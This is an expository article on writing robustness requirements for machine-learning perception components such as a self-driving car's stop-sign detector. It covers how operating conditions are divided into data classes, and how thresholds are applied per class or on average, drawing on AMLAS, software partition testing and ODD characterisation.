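# Robustness requirements for machine-learning components, defined over classes of operating conditions

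## What is a robustness requirement for a machine-learning component?

A robustness requirement for a machine-learning component specifies the conditions under which the component must keep performing as required. A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system, made up of a trained model and the hardware and software that run it. An example is the object detector in a self-driving car, which receives camera images and outputs the positions of pedestrians and road signs. Rain, darkness, a dirty lens or a damaged sign all change the images, and a detector that works well on a clear afternoon may fail in any of these conditions. Before using a component whose failure could injure people, engineers have to decide which of these conditions it must handle. One way to make the requirement testable is to divide the conditions into classes, state what must hold in each class, and name the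 classes to which the requirement does not apply.

Much of the vocabulary comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the process in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, with a stop-sign detector as a worked example. The process has six stages: fixing the scope of the safety claim, writing the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the system. If verification reveals conditions in which the model fails, developers may have to revise the robustness requirement, gather more data and train again. AMLAS deals mainly with models trained on labelled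 examples before deployment, and the 2025 paper excludes large language models.

### Why a trained model has no line-by-line specification

In conventional software, engineers write down what each part of a program must do, and a reviewer can compare the code with that document. Machine learning replaces the detailed specification with a set of examples. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the examples' labels closely enough, so the data encode the requirements, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) put it in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. No line in the finished model corresponds to a statement such as "stop signs are octagonal", so a reviewer cannot check the model against a specification as they would check code.

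People use machine learning for such tasks largely because they cannot write the specification. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) try to specify a pedestrian. The dictionary definition, a person going on foot, leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" is closer to what is meant, but its dictionary definition is "human", and each further definition replaces one vague word with another. At some point a developer has to stop defining the word and use example pictures instead. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the data set is itself part of the specification, and add that it can introduce behaviour that nobody asked for.

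Leaving requirements implicit in the data may be enough for common situations, but it is a weak foundation for rare ones, and accidents tend to be rare. Hawkins and colleagues grant that implicit requirements are an attractive feature of machine learning, but they still expect developers to control rare events through concrete safety requirements. Engineers have to be able to check those requirements from outside the model, so they must state them in terms of the conditions the model will meet, the measures used to judge its output, and the data used to train and test it.

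Researchers have not settled how to specify these requirements. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) cites recent surveys that list the specification of training data as an open challenge. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements for systems with learned parts are rarely available in complete form and are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and expert knowledge. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) takes a more formal approach with "perception contracts", which assign to each state of the system a set of outputs that the perception module may return. A contract holds only over a stated part of the environment, so someone must still write down the conditions first. The evidence that the module satisfies the contract comes from recorded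 inputs and outputs.

### The stop-sign detector

In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a camera on a self-driving car delivers a stream of frames. The detector draws a box around each object in a frame and labels it, for example as "stop sign" or "car". The results go into a database of tracked objects, which a decision component uses to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

The requirements on the detector start from the vehicle. A missed stop sign can end in a collision, so the analysts first decide how many misses per 1,000 miles they would accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The number of stop signs that the car will meet over that distance then gives an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. A car approaching a sign records many frames of it, however, and the decision component gets a fresh chance with each. The frame rate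 and the decision rule therefore determine in how many frames the detector has to succeed. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road determine how far away detection must begin. Three requirements come out of this analysis:

- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres of the vehicle.
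- SR2: the probability that the detector reports a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 exists because a car that brakes for no reason risks being hit from behind. SR3 matters where roads run close together. For example, a car on a motorway should not stop for a sign that applies only to traffic leaving at the junction.

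Paterson and colleagues list the factors behind the three figures but do not show the arithmetic, so the figures are best taken as illustrations. The figures also depend heavily on the rest of the car. At an assumed 30 frames per second, a false-detection rate of 1% would mean about 18 false frames a minute, which is tolerable only if the decision component waits for the same detection in several frames. An advertising board that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so this check removes fewer false detections than it would if errors were independent between frames. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, observes that the link between a system's safety objectives and its model's performance figures is often unclear, and offers an initial method for deriving those figures for an emergency-braking system in aircraft.

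### Performance and robustness

None of the three requirements refers to weather or light. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish performance requirements from robustness requirements and insist on both. A performance requirement sets a number for how well the model must do, using a measure such as classification accuracy or mean squared error. For a pedestrian detector, they suggest an accuracy of at least 0.93 in recognising that a person is present, and a position within 5 pixels of the true one. A robustness requirement sets the conditions under which the model must do that well. In their examples, the component must perform as required across the range of lighting found in operation, and must identify a person whatever the person's pose.

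A model can meet an accuracy threshold on average and still fail completely in one condition. Suppose that heavy fog accounts for 2% of the frames that contain a nearby stop sign. A detector that misses the sign in all of those frames and finds it in 97% of the others scores 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.06% overall, so it passes SR1 if SR1 is read as an average over all driving. Delseny and colleagues argue more generally that average accuracy over a data set is not sufficient grounds for calling a system safe. A robustness requirement addresses this problem because it requires the model to meet its threshold as conditions vary. Paterson and colleagues write theirs this way, over a table of weather, lighting and sign conditions.

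In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform well on inputs "different but similar to those present in the training data". Taken literally, this ties the requirement to the training set. If developers add ten thousand foggy images, fog is no longer "different", even though the road is as foggy as before. In practice, both AMLAS documents take the more useful approach of defining the requirement over the operating environment, with ranges that domain experts choose to cover what the system is likely to meet.

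### Robustness to small changes in pixels

In much of the research literature "robustness" means something narrower. Take an image $x$, a model $f$, and a small change $r$ to the pixel values. The model is locally robust at $x$ if

$$f(x+r) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ with } \|r\| < \epsilon,$$

where $\|r\|$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is a limit that the analyst picks. Interest in the property grew out of a discovery that Delseny and colleagues recount: in 2014 Szegedy and colleagues added noise too faint for a person to see, and a network then took the altered picture for an ostrich. Adversarial training, a common defence, exposes the model during training to the small changes that mislead it most. For some networks, mathematical methods can even prove local robustness, although Paterson and colleagues note that these methods do not yet scale to many of the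 networks that industry uses.

The property does not determine how the component behaves in fog or glare. A typical limit on the change to each pixel is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness scale. Dense fog or a low sun can change large parts of an image by much more, which puts the image outside the region that the guarantee covers. The limit also has no meaning on the road, because nobody can translate 3% of pixel brightness into metres of visibility. Paterson and colleagues make this point when they warn that measures of local robustness can "lose semantic meaning".

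Experiments show that the benefit does not reliably carry over to other conditions either. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested models on a standard collection of small, artificially degraded photographs. Adversarial training helped against noise and many kinds of blur, but it cut accuracy on the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. They attribute the pattern to spatial frequency. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and contrast loss mostly disturb broad gradations of brightness, and adversarial training makes a model rely on the broad gradations rather than the fine detail. One of their own experiments shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. When they trained a model on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

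*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown et al., 2026) compared training methods on traffic signs. In the most severe rain, a model with ordinary training labelled 57.9% of the signs correctly, and one with adversarial training at the 8/255 limit labelled 54.0% correctly. The gap is small and the network simple, so it is safer to conclude only that pixel-level training did not help in rain. Training against weather effects from a learned image generator reached up to 70.2%, still far below what a safety engineer would want.

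Part of the local approach remains usable if ε measures a real operating condition. Paterson and colleagues propose DeepCert, a tool that combines a mathematical model of fog with the network so that ε stands for an amount of fog. The tool can then verify that the network's label for each image in the verification set stays the same below a given amount of fog. An engineer can compare that amount with the fog expected in operation, but could not make this comparison with a limit on pixel changes.

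### Where the requirement sits in a safety case

Developers use a robustness requirement to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language for arguments, for its safety cases. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements, shown here with examples adapted from the stop-sign detector.

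| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a claim to the claims beneath it | Argue over development, then over deployment |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Results of tests on the verification data |
| Context | Information that fixes how to interpret a claim or strategy | The description of the operating environment |
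| Assumption | A statement deliberately left without support | The system safety process identified the right requirements for the detector |
| Justification | A reason for accepting a claim or strategy | Why a region of pixels can stand for a distance in metres |

In the AMLAS pattern, the claim that the model meets its robustness requirements is separate from the claim about performance, and the requirements are included as context. The robustness claim therefore covers only the conditions in that context, and evidence from light fog does not support a claim about dense fog. It also matters whether a statement appears as an assumption or a claim. "Dense fog does not occur on this route" could be an assumption, which the argument does not support, or a claim supported by weather records. The two diagrams look equally tidy, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that the notation does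 not itself establish the truth of an argument.

### Classes of conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the designers intend a system or component to work. A dimension of variation is one feature of those conditions that can change the component's input, such as rain, glare or lens dirt. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for dimensions in the domain itself (patients differ in ethnicity, for example), in outside influences such as weather and the limits of sensors, and in the known ways the technology fails.

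A data class is a set of inputs that share stated values on the chosen dimensions, such as "heavy rain, dark, no glare". Most writing on machine learning, including the 2025 AMLAS paper, uses "class" for the category that the model outputs. Here, "label" means that category, and "class" always means a set of conditions. For example, a stop sign and a speed-limit sign in the same downpour have different labels but belong to the same data class.

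A partition divides the operating conditions into data classes that do not overlap and together cover every condition. A class is in scope if the robustness requirement applies to it and out of scope otherwise. A monitor is a part of the system that detects out-of-scope inputs or conditions during operation.

Exposure is the share of all real operating inputs that fall in a data class, and the exposures of all classes form the operational profile. The 2% for fog in the calculation above was a share of only the frames with a nearby stop sign. A data set is complete if it contains every in-scope class, and representative if the classes occur in the proportions expected in operation. One image from each class makes a data set that is complete but not representative, while a million frames from ordinary driving may match the operational profile closely and still contain no dense fog at night.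 A coverage gap is either a condition that can occur in operation but that no data class describes, or an in-scope class without adequate evidence.

Writing a robustness requirement this way involves three decisions. The first is where to draw the classes. If all rain is one class, successes in drizzle can mask failures in a downpour, but each new dimension multiplies the number of classes that need data. The second is what to demand in each class, whether the same 95% everywhere or a different figure in fog, where a slower car needs less than 80 metres to stop. The third is what to leave out. If dense fog is declared out of scope, the requirement no longer applies to the detector there, but the car may still drive into dense fog, and another part of the system then has to handle it.

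## How are operating conditions divided into classes?

Engineers usually divide operating conditions into classes by choosing the dimensions of variation, picking a few values on each, forming every combination of those values, and removing the combinations that cannot occur. Each remaining combination is a data class. The choice of dimensions and values depends on what the engineers know about the road, the sensor and the model, but the other steps are mechanical.

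### The table for the stop-sign detector

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues offer six features as a possible set.

| Dimension | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle (degrees) | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage | none, minor, severe | 3 |

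Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations. One of them is an intact, fully visible sign in normal light, with no rain, fog or glare. At the other end is a severely damaged, half-hidden sign in the dark, in heavy rain and dense fog, with glare at 60 degrees. The robustness requirement covers the whole table, and a matching data requirement calls for samples of "each viable combination".

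Paterson and colleagues do not list the viable combinations, and the list is harder to write than it looks. For example, glare in the dark can be removed only if "glare" means sunlight, because the headlights of an oncoming car can dazzle a camera at night. Removing it would delete 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations, a quarter of the table. Every deletion also narrows the requirement, so it needs a reason, as any other exclusion does.

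Improbable combinations of conditions should be kept separate from impossible ones. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) extends a test set for a stop-sign recogniser with a tool that looks for missing combinations. Such a tool may propose sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so Sahu and Carlan filter its suggestions by how likely each one is and how hard the images would be to get. This is a sensible way to decide which images to collect first, but it does not justify deleting a class, because a large fleet of cars drives far enough to meet conditions that any one driver would never see.

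### What makes a partition usable

The classes in a partition must not overlap, and together they must cover all the operating conditions. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, apply the same two rules to testing ordinary software. For a machine-learning component, engineers must also be able to tell which class an input belongs to from the data or the metadata recorded with them, and the model should behave similarly throughout each class.

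Overlapping classes cause double counting. If "rain" and "night" are both classes, a rainy night belongs to both, and the exposures add up to more than 100%. Hamlet and Taylor describe fixing this by giving the intersection its own class, so the classes become rainy day, dry night and rainy night. Dry days would need a fourth class. Combining each value on one scale with each value on the others separates the classes automatically, provided the values on each scale are mutually exclusive.

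Each sign in a frame must be classified separately, because damage and obscuration describe a single sign, while rain and fog describe the whole frame. If whole frames were classified, a frame showing one intact sign and one damaged sign would fall in two classes. Frames without a stop sign matter for false detections, but they have no value for damage or obscuration, so only the 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 combinations of weather and light apply to them.

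Taken literally, the detector's table leaves some conditions out. It lists obscuration of 10% and 50%, so a sign that is 30% hidden matches neither. To assign every image to a class, developers would have to replace the listed values with intervals, including an open-ended top interval such as "more than half hidden". They could then declare that top class out of scope, but it would still be part of the partition.

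Changing the intervals in the table cannot account for a dimension that the table omits. For example, an image taken in falling snow has no rain and no fog, so an annotator who follows the table would put it in the same class as a clear afternoon. ASAM's *OpenODD* is a format for machine-readable descriptions of operational design domains. ASAM is an industry association that develops technical standards for car makers and their suppliers. Because a list of attributes can never be exhaustive, *OpenODD* defines completeness relative to a chosen list. A description is complete if it assigns every attribute on that list to the inside or the outside of the domain.

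To decide which class an image belongs to, developers need a record of its operating conditions. Paterson and colleagues use a grid of tick marks with one row per sample. Their third sample has low rain, no fog and glare at 60 degrees. Someone has to fill in this grid. The glare angle could be calculated from the time and the car's position and heading, but the density of fog is hard to judge from a single image. ASAM asks for measurable attributes with a sharp boundary between inside and outside, so "low" and "medium" rain meet its standard only if each is defined by a rate in millimetres per hour.

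### Equivalence classes in ordinary software

Testers of conventional programs divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that the program should treat alike, and then try one or a few inputs from each. In *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, Ostrand and Balcer (1988) turned this practice into a procedure very similar to the one for data classes. The tester reads the specification and identifies the characteristics that affect the program's behaviour, called categories. The tester then divides each category into mutually exclusive choices and notes which choices cannot be combined, and a tool generates the combinations.

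Ostrand and Balcer's main example is a command that searches a file for a pattern of text. It has seven categories, including the length of the pattern, the use of quotation marks and whether the file exists, and the choices within them give 1,944 combinations. Many are contradictory, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks. Removing these leaves 678, which is still too many for so simple a command. Ostrand and Balcer then reduce the total to 125 by marking the choices that always produce an error, which need only one test each. For example, if the file does not exist, the command fails in the same way whatever the pattern is. They also mark three special or redundant choices for a single test each, which reduces the total to 40.

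Reducing the count from 678 to 40 removes combinations that can occur. The tester's understanding of the program justifies removing them, but nobody understands a trained detector in the same way. An engineer might guess that damage to a sign does not matter in dense fog, because the sign is barely visible either way, but would have to test that guess before using it to delete any classes.

The method depends on the assumption that a program behaves uniformly within each class. According to Ostrand and Balcer, testers looking for errors assume that any member of a class would expose an error as well as any other, while testers seeking confidence in the program assume that one correct result means the rest of the class would also give correct results. This assumption is only approximately true. Ostrand and Balcer applied the method to 91 high-level procedures, each roughly equivalent to one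 user command, in a program of about 35,000 statements. It produced 1,022 test cases and uncovered 39 bugs. A separate group then tested the same program and reported 61 further problems, of which 19 were implementation faults.

Hamlet and Taylor call a class homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all of its members or fails on all of them. They show that a tester with suitably homogeneous classes would in effect have a proof that the program is correct, so testers cannot generally expect to obtain them. If a class mixes successes and failures, a few successful tests provide little evidence about its other members. Narrowing other classes does not help as long as one large mixed class remains. After a failure in the field, someone can always blame the class definition, because some finer division would have separated the failing input from the ones that passed.

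### Uniform behaviour in a trained model

In ordinary software, the code gives the assumption some support. A sorting program processes an array of 50 elements and an array of 60 with the same loop, and a tester can read that loop. Ostrand and Balcer describe an earlier proposal by Weyuker and Ostrand, who intersected the classes that the specification suggests with the classes of inputs that follow the same path through the program. The inputs in each resulting class both should be and are treated the same way.

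A typical image network has no comparable paths, because it performs much the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every frame. *DeepTest* (2017), a method for testing neural networks that drive cars, used neuron coverage as a substitute, which measures how many of a network's neurons a set of inputs activates. It treats inputs with similar neuron coverage as members of one equivalence class, on the assumption that the network behaves similarly for all of them. This is a much weaker basis than a shared path through a program, because two images can activate similar numbers of neurons without activating the same ones. The classes also have no meaning in terms of weather or light, so nobody could write a requirement over them.

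Classes of operating conditions are meaningful to engineers, but nothing in the network corresponds to them. Two photographs from the class "heavy rain, dark, no glare" still differ in the background, the tilt of the sign, the position of the droplets and the sensor noise, and any of these may affect the network's output. The altered picture that a network classified as an ostrich is an extreme case, since no table of operating conditions would have placed it in a different class from the original.

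The requirement also rules out expecting the same outcome on every input in a class. A detector that finds the sign in 95% of frames will still miss it in some frames from the easiest classes. An engineer can reasonably ask for a similar failure rate throughout a class, but a single successful image is very little evidence of that rate.

Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, accept that experts cannot know in advance which inputs are equivalent. They start with a class of inputs that an expert believes are equivalent, and keep it as long as the available test cases in it give consistent results. If a new test case gives an inconsistent result, the engineers may have to split the class in two, and Cheng and Yan offer methods for suggesting where. They demonstrate this on several modules for automated driving. If a requirement has to hold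 in only 95% of frames, consistency would have to mean consistent failure rates, because otherwise almost every class would split at its first missed sign.

### Camera degradation: 252 rows or 80.6 million

The table's size becomes a problem as the number of dimensions grows. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply the same procedure to the ways a car's camera can deteriorate. They start from an existing list of thirty "noise factors" and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels, leaving out factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames. Their table has 22 factors in five types, each factor with two or three states. They then build a separate grid for each type.

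| Type | Examples of factors | All combinations | Rows in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | misaligned lens, impurities in the lens | 72 | 72 |
| Change over time | ageing electronics, vibration of the mounting | 36 | 36 |
| Usage | scratches, obstructions, misplaced sensor | 144 | 108 |
| Environment | low light, extreme temperature | 12 | 12 |
| System interaction | windscreen distortion, unstable power supply | 24 | 24 |

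Together the five grids have 252 rows. A single grid that crossed all five types would have 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 rows, or about 80.6 million. Separating the types makes the work feasible, but it leaves out every interaction between types. For example, a scratched lens scatters light, so a scratch probably does more harm when strong light is already saturating the sensor. No row contains both conditions, because scratches belong to the usage type and saturation belongs to the environment type.

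Shahbeigi and colleagues also do not specify whether a row leaves the other four types open or requires them to be normal. If it leaves them open, every image falls in five rows, one from each grid, and the classes overlap. If it requires them to be normal, the only overlap is the row in which nothing is wrong, which appears in all five grids, so there are 248 different situations. But then a camera with both a scratched lens and a distorting windscreen has no class. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the classes together to span the complete intended operating context, and the second reading falls far short of that.

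The paper's treatment of dependencies has a similar gap. The table lists four pairs of factors that occur together and is meant to help remove infeasible combinations, but only the usage grid has fewer rows than all possible combinations. Its reduction from 144 to 108 is consistent with ruling out one combination of two factors, most plausibly a vehicle impact that leaves the sensor in place. The other two dependencies within usage cannot have had the same effect, because the paper's printed rows include a scratched lens without an obstruction and altered vehicle dynamics without a misplaced sensor. The fourth dependency links mounting vibration, classed as change over time, with sensor misplacement, classed as usage. No grid includes both factors, so this dependency removes no combinations.

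Most of these dependencies probably should not remove any combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues write that obstructions and scratches "often co-occur", which still allows a clean lens with a scratch on it. Such a tendency changes the exposure of a class but does not make the other combinations impossible. Even the 36 deleted rows are worth rechecking, since a car can surely be hit without its camera moving.

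The position paper uses illustrative expert input, reports no tests on a model, and leaves the problem of scale to future work. One compromise would be to cross only the types that are likely to interact. Crossing usage with environment would take 108 × 12 = 1,296 rows, slightly fewer than the stop-sign table. The engineers would then have to justify keeping each of the other pairs of types separate.

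### Where to put the boundaries

Rain, fog and obscuration are continuous, so dividing them into classes means choosing intervals. Testers of ordinary software put boundaries where the program's behaviour might change. For the size of an array to be sorted, Ostrand and Balcer suggest the classes 0, 1, 2 to 100, and more than 100. A tester who knows that the program allocates memory in blocks of 256 would add boundaries around 256.

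A requirement sometimes determines the boundary between classes. SR1 requires the detector to find signs up to 80 metres away. Hardly any camera could do this in fog that limits visibility to 60 metres, so a visibility of 80 metres is a natural boundary between classes of fog. This boundary is also practical because an instrument can measure visibility.

Another option is to test the model at increasing levels of fog and put the boundary where performance drops below the threshold. In an illustrative plot from Paterson and colleagues, this happens at 0.5 on the scale of a mathematical fog model. A boundary at 0.5 would separate that model's passes from its failures, but after retraining the drop might come at 0.4 or 0.6, and one class would then contain both passes and failures. Hamlet and Taylor compare drawing classes around known faults to an archer who shoots first and then paints the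 target around the arrow. The performance curve is still a good guide to where the model needs closer testing, but the boundaries in the requirement are more stable if they are based on the operating environment.

Some classes are defined by the model's performance. Shahbeigi and colleagues grade lens scratches as normal if they are visually insignificant, low if the perception system can tolerate them, and high if they impair object detection. Classifying a scratch therefore requires running a detector, and every scratch that causes failures is "high" by definition. Defining the classes by the scratch's length or area would avoid this circularity.

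Performance usually declines gradually along a scale, and when it does, no boundary produces uniform classes. Fog at 0.49 is much more like fog at 0.51 than like clear air. Concentrating tests at the difficult end of each class partly solves this problem. If the detector works in the thickest fog in the class, it will probably work in the rest, as long as performance falls steadily as fog increases. A steady decline is plausible for fog but less so for the angle of glare, where the worst case may lie in the middle of the range.

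If a class is too coarse, the test result depends on which images the testers choose. Suppose a detector finds 98% of signs in moderate rain and 70% in a downpour, and a single class covers both. If nine tenths of the test images show moderate rain, the detector scores 95.2% and passes. If the images are split evenly, the same detector scores 84% and fails.

Classes that are too fine contain too little data. Doubling the number of values on all six scales would increase the number of combinations from 1,728 to 110,592, and real driving would provide very few examples of most of them. If heavy rain, dense fog and severe damage each independently affected 1% of the signs that a car passes, all three would occur together at one sign in a million. Fine divisions also make labelling less reliable, because annotators who can tell drizzle from a downpour may disagree about five grades in between.

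Engineers can refine one part of the table at a time. Splitting "high fog" into two values everywhere adds 432 combinations, whereas splitting it only in the one class that gave inconsistent results adds a single class. Cheng and Yan's approach allows this local refinement. The resulting classes are less regular than a grid, but they use the available data where the model's behaviour varies.

### Sorting data by position in the domain

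For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different kind of division. It describes a domain by the allowed ranges of its parameters and sorts data by where they lie relative to the limits. Its example is a component that works during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Because there is too little take-off data from below sea level, the developers restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of 0 feet and above.

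| Category | Meaning | Example for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of an error in the data | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
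| Novelty | Inside the domain only because its description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air |

According to Kaakai and colleagues, the categories do not overlap when applied to the same part of the system. For example, the point at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component that contains it. Their written definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. Their examples have two parameters at their limits, and requiring two keeps the categories separate. They also recognise infeasible corner cases, such as Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, an altitude at which no airport has a runway. These correspond to the impossible combinations in the stop-sign table.

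These categories serve a different purpose from data classes. They direct attention to the limits of the domain, where an ordinary sample has few points. The thickest permitted fog and the heaviest permitted rain would both be edge cases, although they spoil an image in different ways, so the categories cannot show that a detector copes with one and not the other. The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of parameters, since a box-shaped domain with two parameters has four corners and one with 22 has more than four million. Kaakai and colleagues note that engineers can combine the two approaches, for example by choosing an equivalence class of inputs within the nominal data.

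Novelty is the most useful category when drawing up a table of conditions. In the example, the description covers speed and altitude but not air temperature, so a point that should lie outside the domain appears to be inside it. Snow causes the same problem for the stop-sign table. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may not detect such data, because if the system could recognise the missing feature, the developers would presumably have included it as a parameter. They rely on a thorough search for parameters during development, and on revising the domain when testing or service experience reveals a gap.

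### Deriving the conditions from data

If experts overlook dimensions and misjudge ranges, it is tempting to let recorded data determine the domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a method for doing this. It produces a single region with an inside and an outside rather than a set of classes. Each recorded operating condition $x_i$ inside the domain receives a bell-shaped function,

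$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x - x_i)\right),$$

which equals 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width, which is larger where neighbouring records lie close together and smaller for isolated ones. A combined score then measures how well the records as a whole support a new condition $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

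For instance, if two records each contribute 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold using held-back records, so that no more than a chosen share of genuine operating conditions should fall outside. If they also have records known to be outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby bells until those records score below a fixed limit.

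Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. They knew the true domains, so they could check the results. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of genuine conditions, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either. The researchers also deliberately excluded a region from the vertical domain. The method wrongly accepted 4.2% of the test points in that region, compared with 54.7% for a simpler approach that draws the smallest convex shape around all the records. When the method was also given examples from the excluded region, its error fell to 0.55%.

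The method still needs people to choose which parameters to record. If the data set leaves out air temperature, the domain does too, so the problem of novelty remains. The region also shows where data are dense, which Christensen and colleagues state is different from where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes acceptable conditions that nobody recorded. They present the method as support for expert judgement, mainly for systems about which experts know little.

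Deriving the domain of a robustness requirement from collected data can also hide gaps in the data. Paterson and colleagues write the table of conditions first and use it to decide which images to collect, which is how they discover that their data contain too few examples of heavy rain. A domain derived from the same images would have included little or no heavy rain, so the data set would have looked complete. A derived domain is more useful for checking a table that experts have already written. If operating records repeatedly fall outside the table's classes, the experts have probably missed a value or set a limit too low.

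## How is a requirement written over the classes?

A requirement over data classes consists of a performance measure, a threshold, and a rule for applying the threshold to the classes. Two developers who use the same measure and threshold can still reach opposite verdicts on the same model if their rules differ.

### Five forms of requirement

Suppose we measure the stop-sign detector by its recall, the share of signs that it finds. Let $q_k$ be its recall in class $k$, and let $p_k$ be the share of all stop signs the car meets that are in that class. Class 0, which has the easiest conditions, is the baseline.

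Suppose that 2% of the stop signs the car encounters are in dense fog, and that the detector finds 40% of those. It finds 97% of the signs in all other conditions, which for simplicity form a single class.

| Form | Condition | Result for the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the average | $\sum_k p_k q_k \ge \tau$ | Average of 95.9%, which passes at 95% |
| Same threshold in every class | $q_k \ge \tau$ for every $k$ | 40% in fog, which fails at 95% |
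| Threshold for each class, set by risk | $q_k \ge \tau_k$ for every $k$ | Passes only if the risk analysis accepts 40% in fog |
| Limit on the drop from the baseline | $q_0 - q_k \le \delta$ for every $k$ | Drop of 57 percentage points |
| Threshold tied to human performance | $q_k \ge h_k$ for every $k$ | Passes only if people find no more than 40% of the same signs |

### What an average permits

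The average recall in the first row is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9586. Fog accounts for 2% of the signs but 29% of the misses. If a class contains less than 5% of the signs, a detector can miss every sign in it and still meet a 95% average by being perfect elsewhere, so the average sets no lower limit on recall in that class. If the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign table were equally common, each would contain about 0.06% of the signs.

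Whether the detector passes also depends on where the car drives. If more than 3.5% of the signs are in fog, the average falls below 95% and the same detector fails.

An average is the expected rate of failure in operation. Pai defines a model's probability of failure this way, by adding up the frequencies of all the inputs on which the model is wrong. This measure is suitable if every error does the same harm, but it is misleading when another component combines several frames before acting.

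In Pai's aircraft example, a camera system looks for No Entry signs at an airport and decides from 12 images whether a sign is present. Suppose six detections out of 12 are enough, and errors are independent between images within each condition. A detector with the average miss rate of 4.1% in all conditions would then overlook about one sign in seven million. The invented detector, with the same average, would overlook two thirds of the signs in fog, which amounts to about one in 75 of all signs. Its errors in fog often occur in several images of the same sign, so the other images cannot compensate for them.

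### Thresholds for each class

Applying the same threshold to every class is equivalent to requiring the model to meet it in its worst class. The shares $p_k$ no longer affect whether the model passes, so more fog on a route does not change the result as long as the classes stay the same. However, if the model misses the threshold in even one class, it fails the whole requirement. Developers then have to improve the model, exclude the class, or lower the threshold, and lowering it for every class would also permit worse performance in easy conditions.

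The requirement should also specify whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to a cautious estimate of the true rate. *CODEI* (2025), a method for choosing a robot's sensors and software together, uses a cautious estimate when comparing designs, namely the upper end of a confidence interval. It records these intervals for the rates of missed and false detections for each kind of object, appearance and environment. A condition with little test data has a wide interval, so a few lucky results aren't enough to give a design a low estimated rate.

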